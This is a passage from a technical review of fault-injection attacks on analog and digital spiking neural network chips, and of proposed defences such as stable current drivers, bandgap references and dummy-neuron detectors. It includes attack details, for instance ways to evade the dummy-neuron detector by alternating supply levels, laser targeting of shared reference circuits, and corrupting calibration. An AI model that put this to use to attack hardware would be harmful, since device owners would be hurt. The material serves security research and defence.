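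*STDP-Trained Spiking Neural Network Reliability Assessment Through Fault Injections* (Jouni and Stratigopoulos, 2025) is the closest match to the Penn State-led experiments. Its network also learns MNIST digits through STDP. Jouni and Stratigopoulos injected single and multiple faults before, during and after training. The network tolerated some faults and adapted to others, but some required added protection.

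### Small threshold shifts compared with saturation

*SpikeFI* also tested smaller faults by changing the threshold of one neuron at a time, so it helps connect the saturation experiments with the Penn State-led ones. It used the SLAYER simulator, which sets the resting voltage to zero. A 20% lower threshold therefore means the voltage has to rise 20% less from rest to reach it, as in the analog circuits.

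The changes had a noticeable effect only in the output layer. The N-MNIST network lost accuracy only when an output neuron's threshold fell to about 40% of its normal value or rose to more than double. An 18% change is well within those limits. The gesture network was vulnerable even to small changes, so an 18% change in an output neuron's threshold might do some harm. In both networks, an extreme reduction in the threshold had the same effect as saturation.

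An attack on the power supply would shift many thresholds together, which may be less harmful than changing one alone. Suppose the correct output neuron fires 60 times and its nearest rival 50 times. If a fault makes every output neuron fire 20% more often, the counts become 72 and 60, and the answer stays the same. If only the rival fires 20% more often, the two tie at 60. A saturated neuron would fire at each of the 1,450 time steps in a gesture recording and win easily.

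Changing the threshold range of every neuron reduced accuracy by at most 2.7% of its baseline in the Penn State-led study. In the experiments by Raptis and colleagues, a single well-placed saturated neuron reduced each network's accuracy by 89 to 94% of its baseline.

The comparison spans different networks, tasks and training methods, and none of these studies tested both faults in the same network. *SpikeFI* should make that easy. SLAYER gives all neurons in a layer the same threshold, so to change a single neuron, SpikeFI simulates a copy of the whole layer with a new threshold and keeps only that neuron's output. A researcher could also keep the whole copy's output, which would change the threshold of the entire layer, and compare the two faults in the same network.

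### How an attacker's choice differs from chance

Random and deliberate hardware faults can put a neuron in the same state, but they differ in how the neuron is selected. Cosmic rays, manufacturing defects and ageing affect neurons regardless of their importance. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), for example, exposed a digital spiking network to a neutron beam and used the measured error rate to set the fault rate in its simulations. The average damage matters most for random faults, but the relevant measure for an attack is the worst damage among the neurons that the attacker can reach.

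Random sampling can miss that worst case. Göğebakan and colleagues injected about 16,000 random stuck bits into each of three digital networks, enough to estimate the share of harmful faults to within one percentage point. Most had no effect, but in the gesture network, stuck bits in the output neurons' thresholds changed about 90% of the answers. The published sampling rate implies that only four of the 16,307 injected faults were in those thresholds. The group calls its layer-level results preliminary.

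*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) notes that attackers can use fault injection to deliberately cause only some of the faults that reliability researchers study, and that they can control some faults better than others.

With a laser, an attacker might be able to target one neuron or a small group. Finding the hidden-layer neuron whose failure does the most damage requires the trained network and a way to match each simulated neuron to a spot on the chip. The attacker in the Penn State-led threat model isn't assumed to know that much. The search itself takes little computing, since Raptis and colleagues needed between half a day and two days per network. An attacker who can locate the output neurons doesn't need to search, because saturating any of them makes the network give the same answer for every input.

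Aiming at random would be much less effective. In the N-MNIST network of Raptis and colleagues, only 94 of the 1,790 neurons are in the two layers where one fault can lower accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. If every neuron took up the same area, a random shot would hit one of those 94 about 5% of the time. To saturate a neuron, the laser would also have to keep it firing while the network processes an input, not just trigger one extra spike.

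An attacker with access only to the power port cannot target a single neuron. A moderate change in supply voltage shifts all the neurons on that supply in the same direction, which the single-neuron campaigns do not test. A severe change could silence the whole chip or make every neuron fire, which would stop the network from working but be easy to notice.

Between these extremes, small differences between transistors could determine which neurons fail first, as in the low-voltage neurons of Brandsteert and colleagues. Lowering the supply voltage would then kill a random set of neurons, the kind of fault that the networks tolerated best. Raising it could be more dangerous if it saturated the neurons whose reset circuits had the least margin, since Gleyo and Girau found that saturating even 2% of neurons at random can do considerable harm.

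## Evidence from physical chips

Every accuracy loss reported for a power-supply attack on an analog SNN comes from simulation. Three searches of arXiv and one of the wider web, up to October 2026, found no report of faults being injected into a fabricated analog or mixed-signal SNN chip with voltage changes, lasers or electromagnetic pulses. The searches did not cover PubMed or news sites. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on digital chips that run conventional neural networks, and from radiation tests of neuromorphic chips.

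### Simulated and measured attacks in the 2026 survey

Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed papers published between January 2014 and June 2026 and examined how each tested its claims. They found the strongest physical evidence for side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets by measuring a chip's power consumption or emissions. For example, one group measured the power drawn by an SNN on an FPGA, a chip with configurable digital circuits, and inferred details such as the type of neuron. The evidence for fault injection on fabricated neuromorphic hardware consists mainly of simulations and a few prototypes.

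NeuroHammer, an attack on memristor memories, is typical in that its evidence comes from simulation. Repeated writes to one memristor heat its neighbours until a stored bit flips. The simulated attack reached a 70% flip rate in the targeted cells with fewer than 10,000 accesses. Sorrentino and colleagues treat this result as only indicative because it depends strongly on the spacing, materials and heat flow in the real device. Raptis and colleagues tested their hardware Trojan physically on an FPGA, but their evidence for analog neurons is a transistor-level analysis.

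The survey by Sorrentino and colleagues also covers the two Penn State-led papers. Its summary describes voltage drops and lasers that cause wrong predictions during inference, which could be mistaken for a physical result. The papers' experiments were circuit simulations and tests of a software network with faults during training. The survey's comparison table labels this evidence "HW-oriented evaluation" and notes its limited physical feasibility. The survey therefore does not independently confirm the attack.

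### Attacks on digital neural network chips

Researchers have attacked conventional neural networks on real hardware since 2018. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists 17 earlier examples, all on digital hardware. Twelve of the targets are microcontrollers (small single-chip computers), four are FPGAs and one is a commercial neural network accelerator. Only one example used voltage glitches, the method closest to a supply attack on an SNN. Five disturbed the clock, and the others used lasers or electromagnetic pulses.

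In *DeepLaser* (2018), Breier, Hou and colleagues opened the package of an 8-bit microcontroller and aimed an infrared laser at the back of the silicon while the chip ran a small neural network with 12 hidden neurons. A well-timed pulse made the processor skip one instruction. Depending on the neurons' activation function, this set a neuron's output to zero, reversed its sign or changed it from $y$ to $1-y$. Attacks on softmax, the output layer's function, produced only invalid values or no output.

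The laser experiment covered single faults. Breier and colleagues estimated the effect on digit recognition by simulating larger networks with several faults in the last hidden layer. An attacker would have to fault at least half of that layer's neurons to cause errors on more than half of the images, or three quarters if the fault set their outputs to zero. A neuron whose output is stuck at zero is equivalent to a dead neuron, so the three-quarters figure agrees with the finding that networks tolerate many dead neurons. In 2020, Hou and colleagues reported laser attacks on the same microcontroller, and Hommes and colleagues list the same skipped instructions for both studies.

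Even this partial test was unusual at the time. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) found that researchers had only simulated the other attacks it reviewed, including some described as using lasers or clock glitches. Research on analog SNNs is at a similar stage now.

In the only earlier voltage-glitch study in the list, Etim and Szefer attacked a network that corrects readout errors in quantum computers. The network ran on a microcontroller, and glitches during its early layers caused more misclassifications than glitches during later ones. Hommes and colleagues used both voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses on a 32-bit microcontroller. Their attack needs a network secretly trained to give the attacker's chosen answer when one particular wrong value appears inside it. The fault creates that value, and when it was present, the attack worked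 in at least 95% of cases. Accuracy without the fault stayed close to normal.

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested a commercial accelerator with three image-recognition networks. They placed a small coil over the chip and fired single electromagnetic pulses, about 16,000 in a search for effective settings and 1,536 at known weak spots. At the weak spots, 18 to 31% of pulses reduced accuracy to below 5%, where it stayed until they reloaded the network. Pulses also had this effect when the chip was idle with a network loaded, so they probably corrupted stored data.

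### What carries over to analog neurons

These experiments show that affordable equipment can disturb a packaged chip often enough to corrupt a network's outputs. They show much less about how an attacker would choose which neurons to disturb.

On a microcontroller, the same few circuits compute every neuron in turn, so an attacker selects a neuron by timing the attack. Breier and colleagues' laser affected an area of about 50 by 70 µm, or 0.04% of the surface of a chip 3 mm square. From that spot, they could target any neuron by firing the laser at the right moment. One instruction took 62.5 ns. In the Penn State-led designs, each neuron has its own circuit and all of them work at once, so the attacker has to select neurons by position. This requires a map of the chip and, to hit several neurons, several beams or a wider disturbance.

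A pulse that makes a processor skip an instruction produces the same wrong number every time, and the attack by Hommes and colleagues relies on this. On an analog neuron, the same pulse would shift the membrane voltage by an amount that depends on the probe's position and the transistors the pulse reaches. The neuron might then fire early or late, or the shift might make no difference.

A brief disturbance can cause lasting errors on a mixed-signal chip, but mostly in its digital parts. A capacitor returns to its normal cycle at the next reset, while a flipped bit in the memory that stores connection weights or neuron settings remains until it is rewritten. The results on the Intel accelerator therefore apply more directly to the configuration memory of a chip such as BrainScaleS-2 than to its analog neurons.

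### Radiation tests of spiking chips

The closest physical test of an analog neuron that the searches found involved no attacker. *Total-Ionization-Dose Radiation Effects and Hardening Techniques of a Mixed-Signal Spike Neural Network* (2022) describes a fabricated 180 nm chip with three neurons and two learning synapses. The chip reproduces Pavlov's experiment. After training, the output neuron responds to a "bell" input as it previously did to a "food" input. The chip's neurons, like the Axon Hillock neuron, begin a spike when the membrane voltage passes the switching point of a transistor circuit.

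The researchers exposed the chip to gamma rays and tested it after doses of 300 krad, 500 krad and 1 Mrad. The output neuron's spikes became smaller and less frequent as the dose rose. Radiation had trapped charge in an insulating layer, which increased the leakage through the transistors. The current left to charge the membrane is

$$I_{mem} = I_{in} - I_{leak} - I_{reset}$$

so more leakage slows charging in the same way as a weaker input pulse. The refractory period also became longer.

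This is physical evidence that a smaller charging current lowers the spike rate, which is one link in the supposed supply attack. The learning circuit stores a voltage that follows the output neuron's spike rate, and this voltage also fell. The chip changes its weights only while the voltage is above 0.3 V, so a large enough drop would stop learning. But the largest dose took almost three hours at the stated dose rate. The supply also stayed at its normal 1.8 V, so the experiment gives no estimate of how far a supply change would move the neuron's threshold.

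A test of a digital SNN shows why physical experiments matter even after careful simulation. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* exposed an FPGA running the open-source ODIN spiking processor to a neutron beam. Accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped sharply in two of the six runs that lasted about four hours. The researchers counted 492 bit flips in the synaptic memory during seven hours of short runs and used that rate in their simulations, but those flips do not fully explain the sudden drops. The researchers suspect faults in other parts of the processor that their model omits. A supply attack on an analog chip would also reach circuits that the Penn State-led simulations leave out, such as those that route spikes and store settings.

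Radiation can also cause brief faults in analog parts. *Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor* (2021), which tested an event camera, explains that a particle deposits energy in the material it hits and can cause glitches in both analog and digital hardware.

### Between the power pin and the neuron

The Penn State-led circuit simulations apply 0.8 or 1.2 V directly to the neuron. On a real chip, the attacker may have to change that voltage through a voltage regulator, capacitors and shared wiring. The numbers below are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

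An on-chip regulator compares its output with a stable reference and corrects the difference, but it can only deliver less voltage than it receives. Suppose a board supplies 1.2 V to a regulator that produces 1 V and needs its input to be at least 0.1 V above its output. If an attacker raises the board supply by 20%, to 1.44 V, the neurons still receive 1 V, but if the attacker lowers it by 20%, to 0.96 V, they receive only about 0.86 V. This kind of regulator therefore blocks moderate increases but not deep decreases, and the worst published losses come from lowering the supply.

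Decoupling capacitors, which sit between the supply and ground, smooth out brief changes in voltage. With 1 Ω of resistance in the supply path and 1 µF of capacitance, the voltage takes about 1 µs to respond, so a 0.2 V glitch lasting 100 ns would reach the chip as a dip of about 0.02 V. Attackers often remove the capacitors on the circuit board to avoid this smoothing, though they can't remove those on the chip. Capacitors do not stop a voltage change that lasts longer than the response time.

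The same reasoning weakens Nagarajan and colleagues' assumption that the capacitance of a shared power rail could confine a local fault to one layer. Capacitance can confine a very short fault, but their network experiments keep the fault in place for many images. Over that time the capacitance no longer matters, and the resistance of the wiring determines how far the voltage change spreads. The change would probably shrink gradually with distance across neighbouring neurons, whereas the simulations apply the full 20% shift to some neurons and none to the rest.

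Giving each of the two layers its own supply would avoid this problem, but a change to one supply would then affect the whole layer rather than a chosen share of it.

### The size of a laser spot and an electromagnetic probe

A laser can target a smaller area of a chip than a supply pin can. Breier and colleagues focused theirs to a spot of 15 by 3.5 µm, or about 50 µm². Capacitors take up most of the Axon Hillock neuron's area, and its 2 pF of capacitance would need about 1,000 µm² at an assumed 2 fF per µm². The spot would then cover about a twentieth of one neuron, and a layer of 100 neurons would occupy about 0.1 mm².

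Electromagnetic probes can be too wide to target one layer of a small network. Kučerák and colleagues used coils 1 and 4 mm wide on a chip about 8 mm square. A 1 mm circle covers 0.79 mm², or nearly 800 neurons of this size, so it would include both layers of the simulated network if they were next to each other. On a chip with 10,000 neurons in each layer, the same probe could disturb about 8% of a layer. The partly faulty layers in the Penn State-led simulations are therefore more realistic for very large layers than for the 100-neuron layers simulated.

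| Method | Neurons reached | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Held change at the supply pin | All neurons on that supply | Up or down for as long as the attacker likes, unless a regulator intervenes |
| 1 mm electromagnetic probe | Nearly 800, if each takes 1,000 µm² | Short pulses with uneven strength |
| Focused laser | Part of one neuron, or one shared circuit | Extra current at the illuminated transistors |

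Electromagnetic pulses also have to repeat to imitate a sustained change. The pulse generator that Hommes and colleagues used needed at least 800 ns to regain enough strength for a second fault. That is just fast enough to match the earlier estimate, in which a 100 ns supply drop every 0.9 µs makes an Axon Hillock neuron fire 9% early. It is unknown whether a coil could produce such a clean drop in the supply.

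A laser would probably act on a neuron mainly through current at its membrane, not through its supply. The light frees charge carriers, which flow as a current at the junctions between differently doped regions of silicon. If the local power wiring has a resistance of 10 Ω, the laser must draw 20 mA through it to lower the supply by 0.2 V. The neuron's input pulses are only 200 nA, a hundred thousand times smaller, so even a tiny fraction of that 20 mA at the membrane would be much larger than the input.

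A current that drains the membrane would silence the neuron, and one that charges it could make the neuron fire constantly. Either result looks more like the dead and saturated neurons in the reliability studies than like an 18% threshold shift.

A single laser spot might still disturb a whole layer by hitting a circuit that many neurons share. In the current driver described earlier, the reference branch carries 200 nA. A laser that diverted 64 nA from it would weaken the output pulses by 32%, as much as a 0.8 V supply does. If one reference branch served every driver in a layer, all the layer's inputs would weaken together. A shared threshold reference could be a similar target. Attacking a shared circuit would be more practical than aiming at the layer's neurons one by one, but nobody appears to have tested it.

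### Mismatch, temperature and calibration

Neurons on a real chip also differ from one another before any attack. The 2022 radiation study simulated 500 copies of the Pavlov chip's neuron with random manufacturing differences. They fired at 101.9 Hz on average, with a standard deviation of about 9%. In a neuron without a leak, an 18% lower threshold raises the firing rate by 22%, or about two and a half of those standard deviations. A few neurons might fire that fast by chance, but an attack would shift all of them at once. The Penn State-led network doesn't include this variation, because every neuron in a layer starts with the same threshold.

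Operators of analog chips reduce the differences between neurons through calibration. Software runs each neuron, measures its behaviour and adjusts its settings until the neurons respond alike. BrainScaleS-2 has separate analog settings for each neuron. In the DYNAP chips, another family of mixed-signal neuromorphic processors, neurons in the same core share settings, so software can correct the core's average but not every individual difference.

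Calibration is valid only for the conditions in which it takes place, so it does not correct for a later change in supply voltage unless the chip measures its neurons again. Repeated calibration could correct a sustained fault, but an attacker could also exploit it by lowering the supply voltage during calibration. The software would then choose settings for the low voltage, and the neurons would behave incorrectly once the supply returned to normal.

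The searches covered attacks, not routine measurements, so they do not establish how much BrainScaleS-2 or a DYNAP chip responds to supply voltage. That response depends on where the chip's bias voltages come from. Many low-power neurons use transistors below their normal turn-on voltage, where current rises exponentially with gate voltage. A 10 mV change at the gate typically alters the current by about 30%. A 200 mV supply change would have the same effect if 5% of it reached the gate.

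Temperature has a similarly steep effect. In the same kind of transistor at a fixed gate voltage, current can rise by about 4% per degree, so 5 °C of warming could raise it by about a fifth. Designers therefore often use bias circuits that compensate for temperature. Researchers testing supply faults would have to control the temperature too. Kučerák and colleagues had to cool even their digital accelerator with a fan because heat made its fault rate vary.

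### Memristor, ferroelectric and phase-change neurons

Nagarajan and colleagues cite device experiments showing that pulse height affects how quickly ferroelectric and phase-change neurons fire, which supports part of their claim about these neurons. The experiments do not show how the chip's supply voltage affects those pulses. Memristors and similar devices often need a higher voltage than the surrounding logic, so a chip may generate that voltage separately or regulate it. A 20% change at the power pin would then not necessarily change the pulse height by 20%.

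The firing threshold also responds differently to a low supply. In an Axon Hillock neuron, the threshold drops too, which partly offsets the weaker input. A ferroelectric neuron fires once a critical number of regions in its ferroelectric layer have flipped. That number is a property of the device, so a lower supply does not reduce it. A ferroelectric neuron could therefore be more sensitive to the same drop in pulse height than the analog circuits that the group simulated.

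The size of the effect could be large. A common approximation for ferroelectric switching, Merz's law, gives the switching time as

$$t = t_0\, e^{E_a/E}$$

where $E$ is the applied electric field, $E_a$ is a constant of the material and $t_0$ is the shortest possible time. If $E_a$ is ten times the normal field, a 20% weaker field makes switching about 12 times slower, and a 20% stronger field makes it about five times faster. The ratio of ten is only an example, and a smaller ratio would give a weaker effect.

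The effect of a voltage change on a phase-change neuron is harder to predict. The heat in the material rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so a 20% lower pulse gives about 36% less heat and a 20% higher one about 44% more. Crystals grow fastest at an intermediate temperature, and above a certain point the material melts. Depending on the normal operating temperature, a higher voltage could therefore make the neuron fire sooner, slow it down or erase its progress toward firing.

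None of this is a demonstrated attack. The closest laser study of these materials, *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025), is also a circuit simulation. It models the extra current that a laser causes in a grid of memristors. The simulated attacker could infer stored weights with up to 99.7% accuracy and alter targeted weights by about 143%. Those memristors act as synapses, so the study supports concern about stored weights but does not test whether a supply change makes a memristor neuron fire early or late.

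## Defences and what they cost

The evidence for the proposed defences for analog SNNs, like that for the attacks, comes from simulation. Nagarajan and colleagues redesigned the current driver and both neuron circuits so that input pulses and thresholds stay nearly constant when the supply voltage changes. They also proposed a detector and tested different learning settings. Most of the circuit changes seem to add modest power overheads, between 3% and 25%. However, each change stabilises only one quantity, and even with all of them in place, part of the neurons' timing would still depend on the supply voltage.

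### A current driver with constant output

In the original driver, the pulse height depends on the voltage that the supply leaves across a resistor. The new driver puts a fixed reference voltage, $V_{ref}$, across the resistor instead. An operational amplifier (op-amp) compares the resistor's voltage with $V_{ref}$ and adjusts the gate of a transistor until the two match. The current is then

$$I = \frac{V_{ref}}{R}$$

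and a second transistor with the same gate voltage copies it to the neuron. The supply voltage does not appear in the equation. Nagarajan and colleagues also used long transistors, whose current depends less on the voltage across them. The new driver needs 3% more power than the old one, and its extra area is negligible next to the neurons' capacitors.

The group calls this driver immune to supply attacks but does not report how much its current still varies. Immunity requires that $V_{ref}$ not follow the supply. If $V_{ref}$ came from a resistor divider, a 20% change in supply would still change the current by 20%, only a modest improvement on the original 32%.

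The driver also needs enough supply voltage, because its output transistor sits between the supply and the membrane and holds the current steady only while some voltage remains across it. With a 0.5 V threshold and a 0.8 V supply, at least 0.3 V remains until the neuron fires, which should be enough. With a 0.6 V supply, only 0.1 V would remain just before the neuron fires, and the op-amp might already have failed. *R-STELLAR* (2024) reports a measured example of this weakness in a circuit that protects an encryption chip. A slight supply drop pushed a transistor out of the region where it limits current properly, and a detector on the chip caught the attack within 0.8 ms.

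Fast glitches could be a new problem. The transistor's current depends on the voltage between its gate and the supply, so the op-amp has to adjust the gate voltage whenever the supply voltage changes. If the supply jumped by 0.2 V before the op-amp reacted, the current might briefly rise tenfold or more. At ten times the normal current, a 100 ns pulse would deliver 0.2 pC, a fifth of the charge that the Axon Hillock neuron needs to fire. A small capacitor between the gate and the supply would largely prevent this by making the gate voltage follow the jump. The papers do not report any tests with fast edges.

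### A fixed threshold for the voltage-amplifier neuron

The voltage-amplifier neuron compares its membrane voltage with a separate threshold voltage, so the obvious defence is to take that threshold from a stable source. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest a bandgap reference. This circuit sums two voltages, one that falls as the chip warms and one that rises, so its output barely changes with temperature. It also suppresses most of the effect of changes in the supply voltage.

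The group cites a 2007 design whose output varies by ±0.56% for supply voltages from 0.85 to 1 V at room temperature. The group concludes that the accuracy loss would fall to about 0%, but it appears to have inferred this from the small variation rather than run a separate simulation.

The quoted range covers only 0.15 V of the 0.4 V attack sweep. It leaves out everything above 1 V, as well as 0.8 V, the supply level that the worst accuracy losses are meant to represent. The reference may well hold steady above 1 V, but it may not at 0.8 V, because a bandgap circuit's output sags when its supply falls below a minimum voltage. A designer would need to simulate the reference itself from 0.8 to 1.2 V, or choose one that works at lower voltages.

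The reference adds 65% to the area of the small test network. The journal paper describes this network as having 100 neurons per layer and the conference paper as having 200 neurons, which is the same size. If one reference serves the whole network, it takes up as much area as 130 neurons, since 65% of 200 is 130. Its relative cost for a network of $N$ neurons is then

$$\text{extra area} = \frac{130}{N}$$

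| Neurons that share one reference | Extra area |
|---|---|
| 200 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 0.26% |

These figures leave out the wiring and any amplifiers needed to distribute the voltage across a large chip. Sharing one reference also gives an attacker with a laser a single target that affects every neuron, so a few separate references might be worth their extra area.

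A fixed threshold would not keep this neuron's firing rate constant, because the refractory period also depends on the supply voltage. The earlier estimate split the interval between spikes into about 30% charging time and 70% refractory period. On that estimate, with constant threshold and input, the interval would be about 12% shorter at 0.8 V and 18% longer at 1.2 V, compared with changes of 17% and 24% in the unprotected neuron. A fixed threshold reference would remove only about a quarter to a third of the timing error unless the designer also stabilised the capacitor that sets the refractory period.

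### A comparator or a larger transistor for the Axon Hillock neuron

The Axon Hillock neuron has no separate threshold voltage to stabilise, because it fires at the switching point of its first inverter. Nagarajan and colleagues propose replacing only this inverter, using a comparator that checks the membrane voltage against a bandgap reference. This version needs 11% more power. The group calls the extra area negligible, but that can only refer to the comparator, since the bandgap reference takes up the area of many neurons.

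The comparator also needs bias voltages, which the papers list as 600 mV and 400 mV without naming their source. If a resistor divider on the same supply produced these voltages, some of the original weakness would return. The papers give no accuracy figure for a network of these neurons.

The alternative is to keep the inverter and enlarge its pull-up transistor until its width is 32 times its length. The group reports that this reduces the threshold shift at 0.8 V from about 18% to 5.23% and the accuracy loss from 85.65% to 3.49%, although the 85.65% may result from how the group set thresholds in its simulator. At 1.2 V, the threshold change "increases by 3.2%" and the accuracy loss by 1.4%, but it is unclear whether these are totals or additions to the original changes.

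The larger transistor increases power use by 25% and adds almost no area. It needs no reference voltage, which makes it attractive for a small chip. But the comparator increases power use by less than half as much and should hold the threshold steadier if it has a good reference.

The result for the larger transistor is also hard to reconcile with the textbook inverter equation, in which the switching point moves by a fraction $r/(1+r)$ of any change in supply voltage, and $r$ grows with the strength of the pull-up transistor. The original neuron's threshold moves by 0.43 V per volt, which gives an $r$ of about 0.75. A wider pull-up transistor would increase $r$ and make the threshold more sensitive to the supply. To reduce the shift to 5.23%, $r$ would have to fall to about 0.15, so the pull-up transistor would have to be about 25 times weaker relative to the pull-down one.

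One possible explanation is that the group measured the shift from the original neuron's 0.5 V threshold. A stronger pull-up transistor raises the threshold at every supply level, so the modified neuron's threshold at a 0.8 V supply could be close to 0.5 V and still be far from its own normal value. The group may instead have in effect weakened the transistor, or the label may refer to the wrong transistor. Anyone who wants to use this defence should first repeat the simulation and record the threshold at supplies of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 V.

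### Why fixing one quantity can make the timing worse

When the driver and neuron share a supply, their errors partly cancel. A designer who fixes only one of the two removes this cancellation.

The comparator in the Axon Hillock neuron also fixes only the threshold, not the feedback step that sets every interval after the first spike. The table applies the earlier formulas to a shared supply, without leakage, and assumes that each defence works perfectly.

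| Protected part | First spike at 0.8 V | First spike at 1.2 V | Later intervals at 0.8 V | Later intervals at 1.2 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +21% | −11% | +18% | −9% |
| Driver only | −18% | +17% | −20% | +20% |
| Threshold only | +47% | −24% | +18% | −9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | −20% | +20% |

Fixing only the threshold more than doubles the error in the first spike. Fixing both the threshold and the driver makes the first spike arrive on time, but a neuron that keeps firing would run 25% too fast at 0.8 V and 17% too slow at 1.2 V. Without any protection, it would run 15% too slow at 0.8 V and 10% too fast at 1.2 V. The complete set of published circuit changes could therefore make the speed error slightly worse during continuous firing.

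A fairly simple remedy is to give the neuron's output stage its own regulated supply, which would also keep the height of each spike and the feedback step constant. Regulating the supply to the whole neuron array would have the same effect and might make the individual changes unnecessary.

A circuit simulation with every defence in place could easily check these calculations. It would need to cover many spikes in a row, because a test that stopped at the first spike would miss the remaining error.

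### The dummy neuron

The other proposed circuit detects attacks instead of preventing their effects. Nagarajan and colleagues add a dummy neuron to each layer, with an input that never depends on the image. A dedicated driver sends it 200 nA pulses that last 100 ns and repeat every 200 ns, so under normal conditions it produces the same number of output spikes in a fixed time. In the simulations, a change in supply voltage altered the count over 100 ms by at least 10% for both types of neuron, so a 10% difference could serve as the alarm level.

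The overhead is about 1% in both area and power. Two extra neurons would add that much to a network of 200, so the figure seems to leave little room for the counters and the logic that compares them.

An Axon Hillock dummy neuron would produce about 10,000 spikes in 100 ms, ignoring the width of each spike, so the count is very precise. The detector's limits come from which disturbances reach the dummy and how long they last.

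According to the papers, the method detects only local changes in supply voltage. If the detector compares dummy neurons in different layers, a change to the whole chip's supply voltage shifts all their spike counts together, so the difference stays small. The detector therefore misses the most practical attack in the papers, which requires access only to the power port.

Comparing the dummy's count with a stored count could catch a change to the whole supply, if a clock independent of that supply times the 100 ms window. But if the dummy and its driver share a supply, their errors partly cancel here too. The count would fall by about 15% at 0.8 V and rise by about 10% at 1.2 V, in line with the simulated figure of at least 10%. At 0.9 and 1.1 V it would change by only about 7% and 5%, so a 10% alarm would miss both. An attacker could also hold the supply at 0.8 V for 40% of each window and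 at 1.2 V for the rest, and the two errors would cancel almost exactly.

**A brief glitch.** The count averages over the whole window. The change in the count is

$$\frac{\Delta N}{N} = \frac{\Delta f}{f} \times \frac{t_{glitch}}{100\ \text{ms}}$$

where $\Delta f/f$ is the relative change in the dummy's firing rate during the glitch. If the rate changes by 10% for 10 ms, the count changes by only 1%. Even a glitch that silences the dummy completely has to last 10 ms to reach the alarm level. A single 100 ns glitch would add or remove at most about one spike in 10,000.

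The delay could matter even when the alarm works. If each image took 100 spike intervals of 5 µs, or 0.5 ms, the chip would classify 200 images before the window ended. A 1 ms window would reduce this delay. It would contain about 100 dummy spikes, so a 10% change would be ten spikes, but the alarm would still miss the shortest glitches.

A dummy neuron measures the supply only at its own location, so it can miss a laser aimed elsewhere. A laser aimed at one random neuron in a layer of 100 would hit the single dummy about 1% of the time, and an attacker with a map of the chip could avoid it. More dummies would raise the chance of a hit, but each would require an extra neuron.

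Even a glitch at the power pin may affect the dummy and its neighbours differently. Dana, Monfared and colleagues (2026) found that a voltage glitch disturbs some parts of a chip more than others. The chip's power wiring carries some frequencies better to some places than to others.

The dummies could also raise false alarms. In the simulated Pavlov chip described earlier, random manufacturing differences gave the neurons' firing rates a standard deviation of about 9%. If two dummies varied that much independently, their rates would differ by more than 10% on about four chips in ten, even without an attack. Each chip would therefore need its own stored baseline, measured before an attacker could reach it.

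*Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for authors at a chip-design conference, gives a useful standard for such detectors. It recommends that researchers sweep the attack settings or test the worst case, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to evade it. It also recommends considering false alarms and attackers who trigger the alarm on purpose to stop the chip from working. The dummy neuron's published test covers changes in supply level but not the length, shape or position of a glitch, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

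### Changing how the network learns

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried to make the network itself less sensitive by changing its learning rates, STDP time constant and number of neurons. They repeated the training with threshold ranges from 50% narrower to 50% wider than normal and compared the average accuracy.

| Setting | Values tried, relative to normal | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
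| Learning rates | 1/8 to 2 | +0.83% at half | −3.61% at double |
| STDP time constant | 1/4 to 1.5 | +0.81% at a quarter | −0.26% at 1.25 |
| Neurons per layer | 50, 150, 225 and 400, instead of 100 | +0.94% at 150 | −17.18% at 400 |

Faults should do less damage if each pair of spikes changes the connections less. A lower learning rate shrinks every change, while a shorter time constant mainly shrinks changes from spikes that are far apart in time. For two spikes 20 ms apart, reducing the time constant to a quarter of its normal value cuts the change from 37% to 2% of the maximum.

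According to the journal paper's abstract, the changes recovered 30–47% of the accuracy lost to some of the attacks. The losses were only 1.9% for the attack on the input pulses and 2.7% for the attack on the threshold range. For example, halving the learning rates improved accuracy by 0.83%, which is 31% of the 2.7% loss. None of the changes improved accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

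The recovery figures for the input attack are even less well supported, because all three experiments varied the threshold range, not the input pulses. Nagarajan and colleagues seem to have divided the same average gains by 1.9% to get recoveries of 42% to 47%. They also divided an average gain across many threshold settings by the loss at the single worst setting, so the percentages do not show how much accuracy the network would regain under that attack.

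A gain below one point could be due to chance, since the group does not report repeated training runs. It could also come from settings that improve accuracy even without an attack. Comparing the fault-free accuracy before and after each change would show whether they do. None of these settings was meant to counter the large threshold-value losses, and the group claims a benefit only against the two mildest attacks.

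The result with 400 neurons suggests that simply making the network larger is not a reliable defence. In Theilman and Aimone's spiking equation solver, however, extra redundancy improved robustness, and the network lost little accuracy until about 90% of its spikes were missing. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the solver can rebalance its activity when spikes disappear and the larger digit network may just have been undertrained.

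### Finding and switching off faulty neurons

Reliability researchers have developed defences for neurons that are already dead or saturated. In the most complete proposal, Spyrou and colleagues (2021) combined a training method, two self-tests, a way to switch neurons off and extra neurons in the output layer.

The first defence tried was dropout, the random removal of neurons during training. In the digit network, it removed 10% of the neurons in the input and first layers, 20% in the next two and 50% in the last hidden layer. In the gesture network, it removed 50% of the last hidden layer. Accuracy without faults rose by 0.23 percentage points in the digit network and 5.68 in the gesture network.

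Dropout made dead neurons in the hidden layers almost harmless. It did the same for timing faults in the last hidden layer, even when the group changed one neuron's response time to between 1% and 300% of normal. The timing result is encouraging for small supply faults, but the group tested timing faults in only one neuron at a time. A supply attack would change the timing of every neuron, including those in the output layer, where dropout does not help. Dropout also made some saturation faults worse.

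The remaining task in the hidden layers was to find saturated neurons. Spyrou and colleagues designed two tests:

- The offline test runs while the chip is idle. It sends a short current pulse to all the neurons at once and then checks for spikes that the pulse cannot explain. It adds a switch, a logic gate and a one-bit memory to each neuron.
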